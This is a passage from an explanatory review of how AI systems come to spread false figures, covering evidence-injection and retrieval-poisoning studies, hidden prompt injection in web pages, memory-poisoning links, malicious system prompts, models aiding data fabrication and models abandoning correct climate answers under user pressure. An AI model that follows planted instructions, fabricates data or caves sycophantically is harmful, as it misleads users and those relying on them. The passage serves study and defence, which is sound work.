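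Wan and colleagues' remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, uses a second model to describe what the evidence is meant to make the reader believe. The system places that description before the evidence as a warning, without checking whether the evidence is true. This lowered belief scores by between 8.4% and 40.9%, and worked best when GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence, wrote the warnings. With those warnings, GPT-5's score on the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, undoing a little over half of the rise. With warnings from Qwen2.5, it fell only to 3.51. These reductions are all for false claims. Honest evidence is also meant to persuade, so a warning based on intent might make a model doubt a sound study as well.

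### Evidence with an instruction attached

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, studied an attacker with more control. Their method, Ghostwriter, uses a small language model to restate a false or prejudiced claim with invented statistics, case studies and academic phrasing. It then adds the result to the target model's input, along with an instruction to adopt the claim whenever a question touches on it. The attacker needs access to the text around the user's question, such as the system prompt of a chatbot on a third-party platform. Retrieved pages could in principle contain the same material.

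The researchers had another model, Grok, generate claims in bulk, then filtered them by hand. The resulting 729 claims covered stereotypes, psychological manipulation, and false statements about brands, medicine and politics. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer supported the claim, and its scores closely matched those of 20 human raters. On direct questions about the medical falsehoods, scores rose from 2.6 to 9.0 for GPT-4o's own answers, from 2.1 to 8.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and from 3.1 to 9.1 for DeepSeek-V3's.

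In one published example, a user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help choose between two finalists for a job running crisis operations. Claude cited a made-up survey of more than 5,000 executives, with percentages for men and women, and leaned towards the man. The user had not asked about gender.

Newer models did only somewhat better, with GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus averaging about 8.4 and 8.5 on a sample of 33 claims. Most of the resistance came from separate filters that blocked the input before it reached the model. When the input got through, the answer still endorsed the claim. Yet a model can apparently recognise much of the manipulation in finished answers that it fails to resist when writing its own. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge answers from GPT-4o, it flagged 93% of the manipulated ones and 11% of the normal ones as unsafe.

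To measure how much the invented evidence contributed, the researchers replaced it with a short supporting sentence of the kind used in PoisonedRAG and kept the instruction. For brand claims, the plain sentence scored 8.2 and the Ghostwriter text 9.0. For medical claims, the scores were 3.9 and 8.1. Invented statistics and citations therefore mattered most for claims the model was less likely to accept without them. A plain assertion might be enough for a mundane subject, such as how many firms use chatbots.

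In a sample of 20 topics, models given the plain sentences attributed the claim to an outside source in 70% of answers and added a caution or an opposing view in 55%. With Ghostwriter's text, those rates were 5% and 10%. The attack was also weaker when the researchers supplied the evidence without the instruction, because models then tended to treat it as something to quote. Attribution gives some protection against a planted opinion, since the reader can see whose opinion it is, but less against a planted statistic, because people expect a statistic to come with a source.

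Warnings in the user's question or the system prompt did little to stop the Ghostwriter attack. Checking the finished answers worked better. The best detector was gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available model that applies a written policy. With a policy written for this attack, it caught 80.5% of manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal ones. On two older collections of biased and hateful statements, the detection rate fell to 76.8% and 72.3%.

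The detector's usefulness depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers are manipulated. The detector would catch about 80 of them and raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct. The policy was also designed to address harmful or slanted viewpoints, so an answer that gave 62% for chatbot use in Portugal would probably not violate it.

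### When memory and sources disagree

There are good reasons for a model to follow its sources. Its memory goes out of date, and it can hallucinate. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and the company had two interim chiefs within days before he returned. A model with training data up to April 2023 could have answered questions about this correctly only by accepting news reports over its memory. A model that held to what it had learned would also be no use for current figures, such as last month's unemployment rate, and nobody could correct its mistakes by showing it a better source.

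The reply is right for honest sources, but PoisonedRAG relied on the same behaviour. One of its false answers was that Tim Cook had become chief executive of OpenAI in 2024. A planted report of that appointment and a true report of a real one look alike to a model whose training data ends in 2023, because both contradict what it learned and both are the kind of text that retrieval is meant to supply. A rule that made the model reject the planted report would also make it reject the true one.

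Probability theory gives a more exact version of the rule. How far a page should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely such a page is to exist if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after reading = odds before × P(such a page | claim true) ÷ P(such a page | claim false)

Suppose a model starts with a 20% probability that a claim is true, then reads a page supporting it with a named institute, a date and a sample size. If such a page is ten times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 71%. If anyone can generate the page in seconds, it may be closer to 1.2 times as likely, and the probability rises only to 23%. Models learned from text written mostly when those details took some effort to fake, so they may still treat the details as equally strong evidence now.

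Following sources is thus reasonable only to the extent that a model can tell which ones deserve trust, and the experiments above suggest that a page's wording is a poor guide. Memory helps where it is strong, as with the plain falsehoods in Wan and colleagues' test, which GPT-5 stopped short of believing. It helps much less with an obscure statistic. No model has a figure in memory for chatbot use among small Portuguese firms, so the 62% contradicts nothing there, and a model that gave its memory priority would still have only the planted page to go on.

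The remaining option is to compare sources. Martinez recommends that AI search services check several independent sources and look for conflicts of interest, and partitioned retrieval builds a similar comparison into the system. But the sources must actually be independent, and five pages by one author can look like agreement among several authors. A separate fact-checking model may have the same problem. Wei and colleagues warn that automated fact-checkers that retrieve their evidence can reach the wrong verdict when someone has planted documents in the collection they search.

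## False figures produced on instruction, 2023 to 2026

A manipulator can tell the model what to say without altering its sources. The user can do this, and so can the operator who writes the chatbot's system prompt. Outsiders can do it by putting an instruction on a web page that the model reads, or in a link that opens the chatbot with a message already typed in. A user who deliberately asks for a false figure deceives the people who see it later, while the other methods usually deceive the user.

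### How checkers exposed a fake clinical trial

In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4 could fabricate a clinical dataset. They used a version that could write and run code to analyse data, and asked it for data on surgery for keratoconus, a condition in which the cornea thins and vision gets worse. Surgeons can replace the full thickness of the cornea or only its outer layers, and the researchers asked for data in which the second operation did better. Hanson reports in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge* that GPT-4 took the desired values and compiled a database that would look plausible to an untrained eye. The result they requested was also wrong, since a real trial with 77 participants in 2010 found that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa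 FAPESP.

*Nature* worked with two outside researchers, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the data. They found patients whose sex did not match their names, and no link between eyesight before and after surgery. The second finding is weaker evidence than the first. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, which is based on the same file, obtained from the researchers, says the two eyesight measurements would not be expected to be closely related.

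That second analysis still turned up seven flaws, including the mismatched names. The file had no missing values, although real studies nearly always lose some. Suspiciously many patients were 17 years old. Some operations fell on weekends, when surgeons rarely schedule non-urgent work, and one measure of vision took only five different values. The digits were also uneven. In many kinds of measurement, the later digits are spread almost evenly from 0 to 9, and a chi-square test adds up how far the counts stray from that:

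χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

In a file of 300 measurements, each final digit should appear about 30 times. If 7 appears 60 times and the other nine digits about 27 times each, χ² is about 33. Chance alone would produce a value that high in fewer than one in a thousand files.

GPT-4 got the difference between the operations right because the researchers had asked for it. The flaws were mostly in details that a forger might not think to mention. This suggests that a forger who knew the checks could ask for those details too. The same group tested this in 2025 with new co-authors.

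In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 statistical tests on them, 103 (33.9%) found a sign of fabrication. The researchers then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions to avoid such signs, and used it to make 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication in these, and four of the new datasets passed as authentic.

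Wilkinson was fairly relaxed about the first experiment, telling Hanson that every GPT dataset he had examined would fail modest scrutiny and that most data fraud is done by "low-skill fabricators" who would not know what to ask for. The follow-up weakens this argument, because one skilled person can build a customised model that many unskilled people use. But eight of the 12 improved datasets still failed, and the tests covered only the numbers. A real trial also leaves an entry in a public registry, written procedures and backup files, none of which a chatbot can supply after the fact.

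Wilkinson was more worried about existing fraud. One journal editor who obtained the patient-level data behind trials submitted to his journal estimated that about one in four had critical flaws because of false data. Systematic reviews, which pool many trials and shape medical guidelines, check whether a study used good methods but not whether it took place, so a fake trial with a well-written methods section can pass.

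### What newer models do with such requests

Some newer models are much less likely to help. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a 2026 test of 13 models on requests ranging from naive curiosity to outright academic fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. After a few simple follow-ups, such as a request for more detail, every model helped with at least some of the requests. In one case, Grok-4 wrote a machine learning paper with invented benchmark results.

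The Claude models resisted best. Alexander Alemi, one of the two people behind the test, works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he took part in a personal capacity. Anthropic's own test used a stricter criterion, counting how often a model generated content that someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and Grok-3 more than 30%.

In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) of the University of Colorado Boulder also found large differences between models. They wrote 270 scenarios about research misconduct, such as inventing results or hiding a conflict of interest. Each scenario had four versions of the improper request, from "most overt" to "most covert", and a fifth version that asked for legitimate help. In one scenario, a researcher's experiment has stopped early. The most overt version asks whether it is acceptable to calculate the missing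 results from the trend and report them. The most covert version asks for the finished table as if this were routine work.

Sixteen models released between 2024 and 2026 refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert ones. Newer models generally refused more often, but they still did worse on covert requests than on overt ones. Fabrication was among the categories the models were most likely to help with. They refused 71.6% of the most overt requests from users who were knowingly cutting corners under pressure, compared with 76.2% from users who intended outright deception.

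*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) asked eight models to judge the requests without carrying them out. The models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct. When given the same requests as tasks, they refused only about a third. They complied with 66% of the covert requests they had identified as misconduct. Across all the improper requests that each model had identified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

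The 91% somewhat overstates how well the models recognise misconduct, because they also judged about one in four legitimate requests to be misconduct. Still, failure to recognise misconduct cannot explain most of the help they gave. The form of the request matters more. When Meguimtsop and Acuna turned instructions into questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. Many of the most overt requests were questions of this kind, so the earlier fall from 79.4% to 28.3% may come partly from the change from asking permission to assigning work, and only partly from the disguise.

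A model's stated disapproval of fake data is therefore a poor guide to whether it will produce them. Someone can also copy an invented table out of the chat without any sign of how it was made. If they post it online, an AI system that later retrieves it will have no indication that the data were invented.

### Correct answers that change under pressure

Models can also make false statements that users didn't ask for. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

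The researchers then challenged 15 models on answers they had got right. They first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

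From a starting point of about 90%, such a drop would still leave more than half of the answers correct. "Every model gave way" therefore means that each model abandoned some, but not all, of its correct answers. More worryingly, roughly eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement, before anyone had claimed expertise or offered evidence. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, crude written evidence had hardly any effect. A user's objection apparently needs much less support than a claim in a document to change a model's answer.

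This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. In *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026), Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, calls it a design flaw and says models are "incentivised to agree with their user". That incentive probably comes partly from training on answers that people have ranked, since people may well prefer answers they agree with.

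Models should hold to established climate science more firmly than to an answer about an obscure statistic. Suppose the consultant from the earlier example asks a careful model about chatbot use among small Portuguese firms, and it replies that it can find no reliable figure. If she objects that she has seen 62% somewhere, the model may well accept that figure. She now believes that two sources agree, even though nobody has deceived her.

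A user can reduce this risk by asking neutrally and leaving out the figure they expect. If a model changes its answer after an objection, it helps to check whether it has found new evidence. Models are not very good at judging evidence, however. When researchers asked models whether given evidence supported or undercut a scientific claim, the best models were right only 71–77% of the time.

### What an operator can do with the system prompt

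Users know what they typed, but not what instructions the model received in the system prompt. Many companies build chatbots on models they rent from OpenAI, Google and others, and write their own system prompts.

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, June 2025), Modi and colleagues tested what a dishonest operator could do. They used developer interfaces to give five models hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with invented references to real journals. They then asked each model ten questions twice, including whether sunscreen causes skin cancer and whether 5G causes infertility.

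Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each complied all 20 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 8 times and declined 12 times. With only 20 answers per model, Claude's 40% is a rough estimate, but the other four results leave little doubt that those models would follow such instructions. The researchers also built a working prototype in OpenAI's GPT Store, a public catalogue of customised chatbots, and found existing tools there that produced health disinformation.

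All five models date from 2024, and the study did not measure whether anyone believed the answers. The invented references were the weakest point of the answers, because a reader who looked up the cited article in the named journal would not find it. Few people look up every reference, though, and a patient has little reason to suspect a chatbot that describes itself as a health assistant.

Operators can also use the system prompt to make a model more careful. Meguimtsop and Acuna tried adding either an instruction to assess the request before responding or a reminder of the principles of responsible research. Refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87% with the instruction and to 86% with the reminder. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 2% to 6% and 4% respectively. Such additions offer no protection against an operator who wants false answers.

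### Grok in May 2025

The best-known case of a changed system prompt involved a developer's own chatbot. On 14 May 2025, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

In the same week, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of about six million to mainstream sources, then expressed scepticism about it "without primary evidence", adding that people can manipulate figures for political ends. The figure rests on a very large body of primary evidence, including Nazi Germany's own records and population statistics from before and after the war. Presenting a well-documented number as doubtful could do similar damage to giving a false one, and it leaves no wrong figure for a fact-checker to correct.

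xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that this broke its internal policies, but it did not name the person responsible. Its statement explains the remarks about South Africa. The link to the Holocaust answer is less certain, because it comes largely from Grok's later replies, which blamed a programming error on the same day. A model has no reliable knowledge of who changed its settings or why, so its own account is weak evidence.

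It was the second such episode that year. In February, users had discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. That instruction is more relevant to sourced figures because it removed some of the evidence Grok could use to write an answer, rather than dictating the answer itself.

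After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised a review before any employee could change them and a team to monitor answers around the clock. Outsiders can therefore notice an instruction that favours a source or a conclusion, and see when it changed. However, users cannot confirm that the published prompts are the ones in use, and someone who changes a prompt without permission may not publish the change.

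### Instructions hidden in a web page

Outsiders without access to the system prompt can still use prompt injection by putting a sentence on a web page that the model may treat as a command. If the author hides the sentence, a person looking at the page won't see it, but the model will still read it.

In December 2024, *The Guardian* tested whether text hidden from human visitors to a web page could manipulate ChatGPT's search feature, which was then available only to paying customers. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper built a fake page of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. When the page included hidden text with instructions to rate the camera favourably, ChatGPT did so even though the visible reviews were negative.

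The test showed that hidden text could outweigh the visible reviews in ChatGPT's answer. Users would struggle to discover this, because someone who followed the link to check the answer would have found bad reviews and nothing to explain why the answer was so positive. The test directed ChatGPT to the page, so it did not show that a search would have found it.

Developers have added defences since then. Microsoft says that its Copilot assistant filters out known patterns of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and monitors for new attacks. Several previously reported behaviours could no longer be reproduced. *The Guardian*'s result is therefore evidence only of how ChatGPT handled the page in late 2024. Models remain vulnerable as long as they take in data and instructions through the same channel, and a filter for known patterns can miss new ones.

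Filters can also look for commands addressed to a chatbot, which are out of place in a camera review, but an ordinary page with a false statistic contains no such command. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, false passages of that kind succeeded slightly more often than direct commands. Better filters may push manipulators towards plain false statements.

### Links that write to a chatbot's memory

An injected instruction on a page normally affects only the conversation in which the model reads it, but if it leads the chatbot to save a note, it can affect later conversations too. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

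Clicking such a button opens the user's chatbot with a message already filled in. The button is presented as a way to summarise the article, but the message also tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves that instruction, it will treat it as the user's own preference. The company needs no password because the user gives it access by clicking.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different messages of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Some messages were written only to gain trusted status, while the most aggressive were written to place whole passages of advertising in the chatbot's memory. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website help explain how so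 many companies came to use them.

Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". It has strong evidence that companies attempted it but little evidence of the effects. The count of 50 refers to distinct messages, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many chatbots saved a note, or whether any later answer changed. It says that results varied between chatbots and over time.

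| | What Microsoft's account supports |
|---|---|
| Companies sent links meant to alter a chatbot's memory | Observed, about 50 distinct messages from 31 companies |
| Such a link can leave a note in a chatbot's saved memory | Demonstrated once, with a fictional website |
| Real users' chatbots saved these notes | Not measured |
| The notes changed later recommendations or figures | Not measured; the examples of harm are invented scenarios |

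In one of those scenarios, which is plausible but did not happen, a finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions because of a link clicked weeks earlier. However, the researchers looked mainly at links in email and would have missed buttons that people clicked while browsing, so the number of companies involved may be higher than 31.

A note that marks a source as trusted doesn't contain a false figure, but it could make an assistant more likely to repeat one. If the consultant had once clicked a summary button on the chatbot company's blog, her assistant might prefer that company's 62% to a cautious report from somebody else. Microsoft also warns that many of these sites have comment sections, and a chatbot that treats the whole site as authoritative may also trust whatever strangers post there.

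Most chatbots that keep notes let users see them. Microsoft advises opening the list of notes in the settings, deleting any entry the user does not remember creating, and clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under "Saved memories" in the personalisation settings, where users can also turn the feature off. Entries that call a company trusted, authoritative or the best choice are especially suspect. Users can hover over a summary button to see where it leads before clicking it, or avoid it by opening the chatbot themselves and giving it the article.

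Microsoft also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. The explanation may reveal the saved note, but a model can just as easily give plausible reasons that have little to do with it. Asking the same question again with memory turned off is a more direct check. Because answers vary between attempts, it takes several tries with memory on and several with it off before a difference suggests that the saved notes are responsible.

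## Why users accept the figures: experiments from 2025

A false figure does no harm until somebody believes it. The consultant from the earlier example has only the AI's 62% and the link beside it to go on. Experiments published in 2025 measured the effects of several things that could persuade her, including the link, the AI's verdict, the reasons it gives and the number of facts it supplies. These effects vary widely in size, and the link's is among the smallest.

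### Citations

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it also suggests that someone else supports the answer, which can persuade even readers who never click. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each submit ten of their own questions to a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and returned answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Citations appeared as numbers that showed a web address when a participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants got citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others got addresses taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about cooking.

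People already trusted answers without citations a good deal, giving them an average trust rating of 7.73 on a scale from 1 to 10. Citations raised the average by only about 0.4 points, to 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their own regression gives this claim little support. It puts the effect of having a citation at +0.394 points and the effect of that citation being random at −0.268, which leaves a random citation only slightly better than none:

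0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

The researchers do not report a test of whether 0.126 differs from zero. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each were independent, although each person gave ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that an irrelevant citation lowers an answer's rating little, if at all, compared with no citation. An answer citing a planted page would usually be rated higher than one with an irrelevant citation, because the page's subject matches the question.

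Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They kept the wording of each answer the same and changed only what surrounded it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. They measured trust as the average of the five ratings, with bias reversed.

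| What participants saw | Compared with | Change in trust (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | The same AI answer without links | +0.09 |
| One broken or irrelevant link | Valid links only | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Coloured highlighting of doubtful statements, with or without highlighting of supported ones | The plain AI answer | −0.16 |
| Highlighting of doubtful statements only | Highlighting of both kinds | −0.34 |
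| A note that few users found the answer helpful | A note that most users did | −0.21 |
| An introduction to how AI search works | The plain AI answer | −0.01 (could be chance) |

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, or 1.5% of the scale's range. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for people who did not work in technology.

Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the links affected trust by replacing one link in some of the answers. The replacement was broken in five of the questions and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust hardly changed, and it did not fall even when the bad link was in the first answer a participant read, which was the one people spent the most time on.

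This is good evidence that people don't notice one broken link, but any other links in the answer still worked, so it does not show how people react when every source is bad. The result for irrelevant links is much less precise than the result for broken ones because it is based on only two questions. The true effect could be a drop of about 0.14 points, which is more than the whole benefit of having links.

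One of Google's answers already contained an error, which made it a more natural test. Asked how governments fight inflation, the AI included higher public spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article with "Fight Deflation" in its title. Participants still trusted that answer more when links were added.

### Warnings and other people's opinions

Highlighting was the only design in Li and Aral's experiment that flagged particular statements. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose the orange passages by looking for claims that other web pages contradicted. People responded to these warnings, especially when an answer had only orange highlights.

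Readers lowered their ratings when they had a visible reason to, which is encouraging for calibrated trust. The highlighting would help less against the consultant's 62%, because a search for similar content would find the chatbot company's page and the false figure could be highlighted green. Li and Aral never tested green highlighting by itself, so their results do not show how much trust it would add to a false statement.

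The researchers made up the percentages in the notes about other users. Each note gave the share of users who had supposedly found information on the topic helpful, a number the computer drew at random from 65 to 95% in one version and from 5 to 35% in the other. Trust in the same answer was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages than with the high ones. The fabricated percentages, which had no source, therefore changed people's opinion of a text more than genuine reference links did, although this effect is the difference between high and low percentages. Compared with answers that had no such note, the two versions together made almost no difference.

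### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions instead of using one's own judgment. The simplest way to test for it with AI answers is to have a system state a verdict without reasons or sources and see whether people change their minds.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how an AI system's verdicts and explanations affect belief in news headlines. The 589 US participants each rated 20 headlines, some true and some false, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then declared each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Around half of the participants saw only the verdict, while the rest also saw a reason for it.

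When the AI wrongly called a false headline true and gave no reason, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points, or about 18% of the scale's range. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links raised trust by 1.5%. The comparison is rough because one experiment measured belief in a claim and the other measured trust in a text, but it suggests that the answer itself persuades users more than its citation does.

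Danry and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by an AI verdict given without an explanation. They did not include a human adviser, so we can't tell whether participants were deferring to machines or were simply willing to take advice. Li and Aral came closer to separating the two by telling some participants that a text came from generative AI and others that the same text was an ordinary search result. Participants rated the text 0.04 points higher on trust when it was labelled a search result, but this difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test. They were also slightly more willing to share the text with a friend when it had that label.

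In early 2024, US adults did not trust an answer more because it was labeled "AI". People may defer to AI search, as they did to older search engines, because it usually gives them something useful. If so, they should defer to it more as they become familiar with it. Frequent users of AI search in Li and Aral's sample did trust its answers more, but people who already trusted AI may have used it more often.

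### Reasons

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, an AI system's wrong verdicts were more convincing when it added a false explanation. The verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation added another 0.32. False explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than the verdict alone did.

The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, write these explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. Such details make the event easy to picture, and few people would look up the route.

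Explanations may persuade partly through their form. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a trivial one. Danry and colleagues' own results suggest that content matters too. They classed an explanation as logically valid if the verdict would follow from it, assuming it was true. Belief ratings for false headlines were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, roughly the whole increase that explanations had added.

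When the AI called a true headline false, flawed logic in its explanation did not measurably protect readers from being misled. Readers believed these headlines slightly less with invalid explanations than with valid ones (by 0.31 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. Danry and colleagues conclude that a false explanation can reduce belief in a true headline whether or not its logic holds.

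MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the experiment, recommends teaching people logical thinking. This could help them spot explanations that drift off the subject, but it would do little against invented statistics, because the logic behind them is usually sound. If an AI cites a nonexistent survey to claim that 62% of Portuguese firms use chatbots, the claim follows from the cited evidence, and readers can't tell from the logic that the survey was invented.

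Danry and colleagues also found no reliable link between reflective thinking and resistance to the AI's wrong verdicts. They measured reflective thinking with three puzzles from a standard test of whether someone reconsiders a tempting first answer. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more when the AI explained them. Overconfidence could account for this, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's response, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

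The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and stir more emotion. But the reason may simply be that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Somebody who already rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point when the AI correctly calls it false, but three points when the AI wrongly calls it true.

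A 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, described the same experiment with a second group of about 600 people, who judged trivia instead of headlines. One printed example states that an aircraft's black box is black. The researchers listed this as true and gave an "honest" explanation about matte black paint. They labelled as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it, although flight recorders really are bright orange. Each researcher had checked the explanations after instruction from a professional fact-checker, but they still missed the error. The main results do not depend on this item, but it illustrates how convincing a specific, technical detail can be.

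### Many facts at once

An answer can also persuade by supplying more facts than a reader can check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a position on the issue from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

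The models followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Some told the model to use a technique from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared would make AI especially persuasive, added less than half a point on average.

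Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims in each conversation that could be fact-checked. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, so instructing a model to use many facts may also have improved its arguments in other ways. However, the association held across models and training methods. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested.

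When that version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more factual claims, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 and 14 percentage points in two of the experiments. A model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a system made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. An average system in the study made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these out gives the number of false claims that a listener would hear:

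22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 for the most persuasive system

5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 for the average one

To test whether lying makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not improve and, if anything, fell slightly. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of asking models for facts, perhaps because a model keeps making claims after it has run out of good evidence.

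Invented statistics are easier to produce than real ones and seem to persuade about as well, which is enough for a manipulator. The test of deliberate fabrication was weak because the instruction to fabricate changed the share of false claims so little, but there was no evidence in the data that listeners discounted the false material.

The experiments measured opinions on policy, not whether participants believed or remembered any particular fact. Someone may favour a tax more after the conversation without remembering any of the numbers in it. The consultant needs only one number, and a short search answer contains few claims. The finding applies more directly to long chats and AI-written reports, where a false figure may be one of dozens.

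### How often people open the source

These effects would matter less if people routinely looked at the sources. The best measurements of real behaviour come from Pew Research Center, which analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and published its findings on clicks that July. About 58% of the adults ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the total number of searches as nearly 69,000.

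People clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to findings quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did.

The summaries probably do not cause all of that last difference. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries. The AI answered 49% of questions, but only 4% of searches by people trying to reach a particular website. Someone who types the name of their bank will almost certainly click a result. Searches without a summary therefore include many that would have ended in a click even with one.

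The 1% figure is less open to this objection, but it does not measure how often people check facts either. Many searches involve nothing worth verifying, and some people will have clicked to read more rather than to check the answer. Others may have verified it by running a second search. Pew's data also cover only Google's summaries in a single month of 2025, and people who use a chatbot for research may behave differently.

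Ding and colleagues recorded a higher rate using a much looser definition. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that included any, or 9.8%. Hovering only revealed the source's address, so this is an upper limit on how often people could have read a source. About 42% of the participants who saw citations hovered over at least one, with 58% doing so among those who saw five per answer and 25% among those who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because five citation numbers are easier to brush with a mouse than one.

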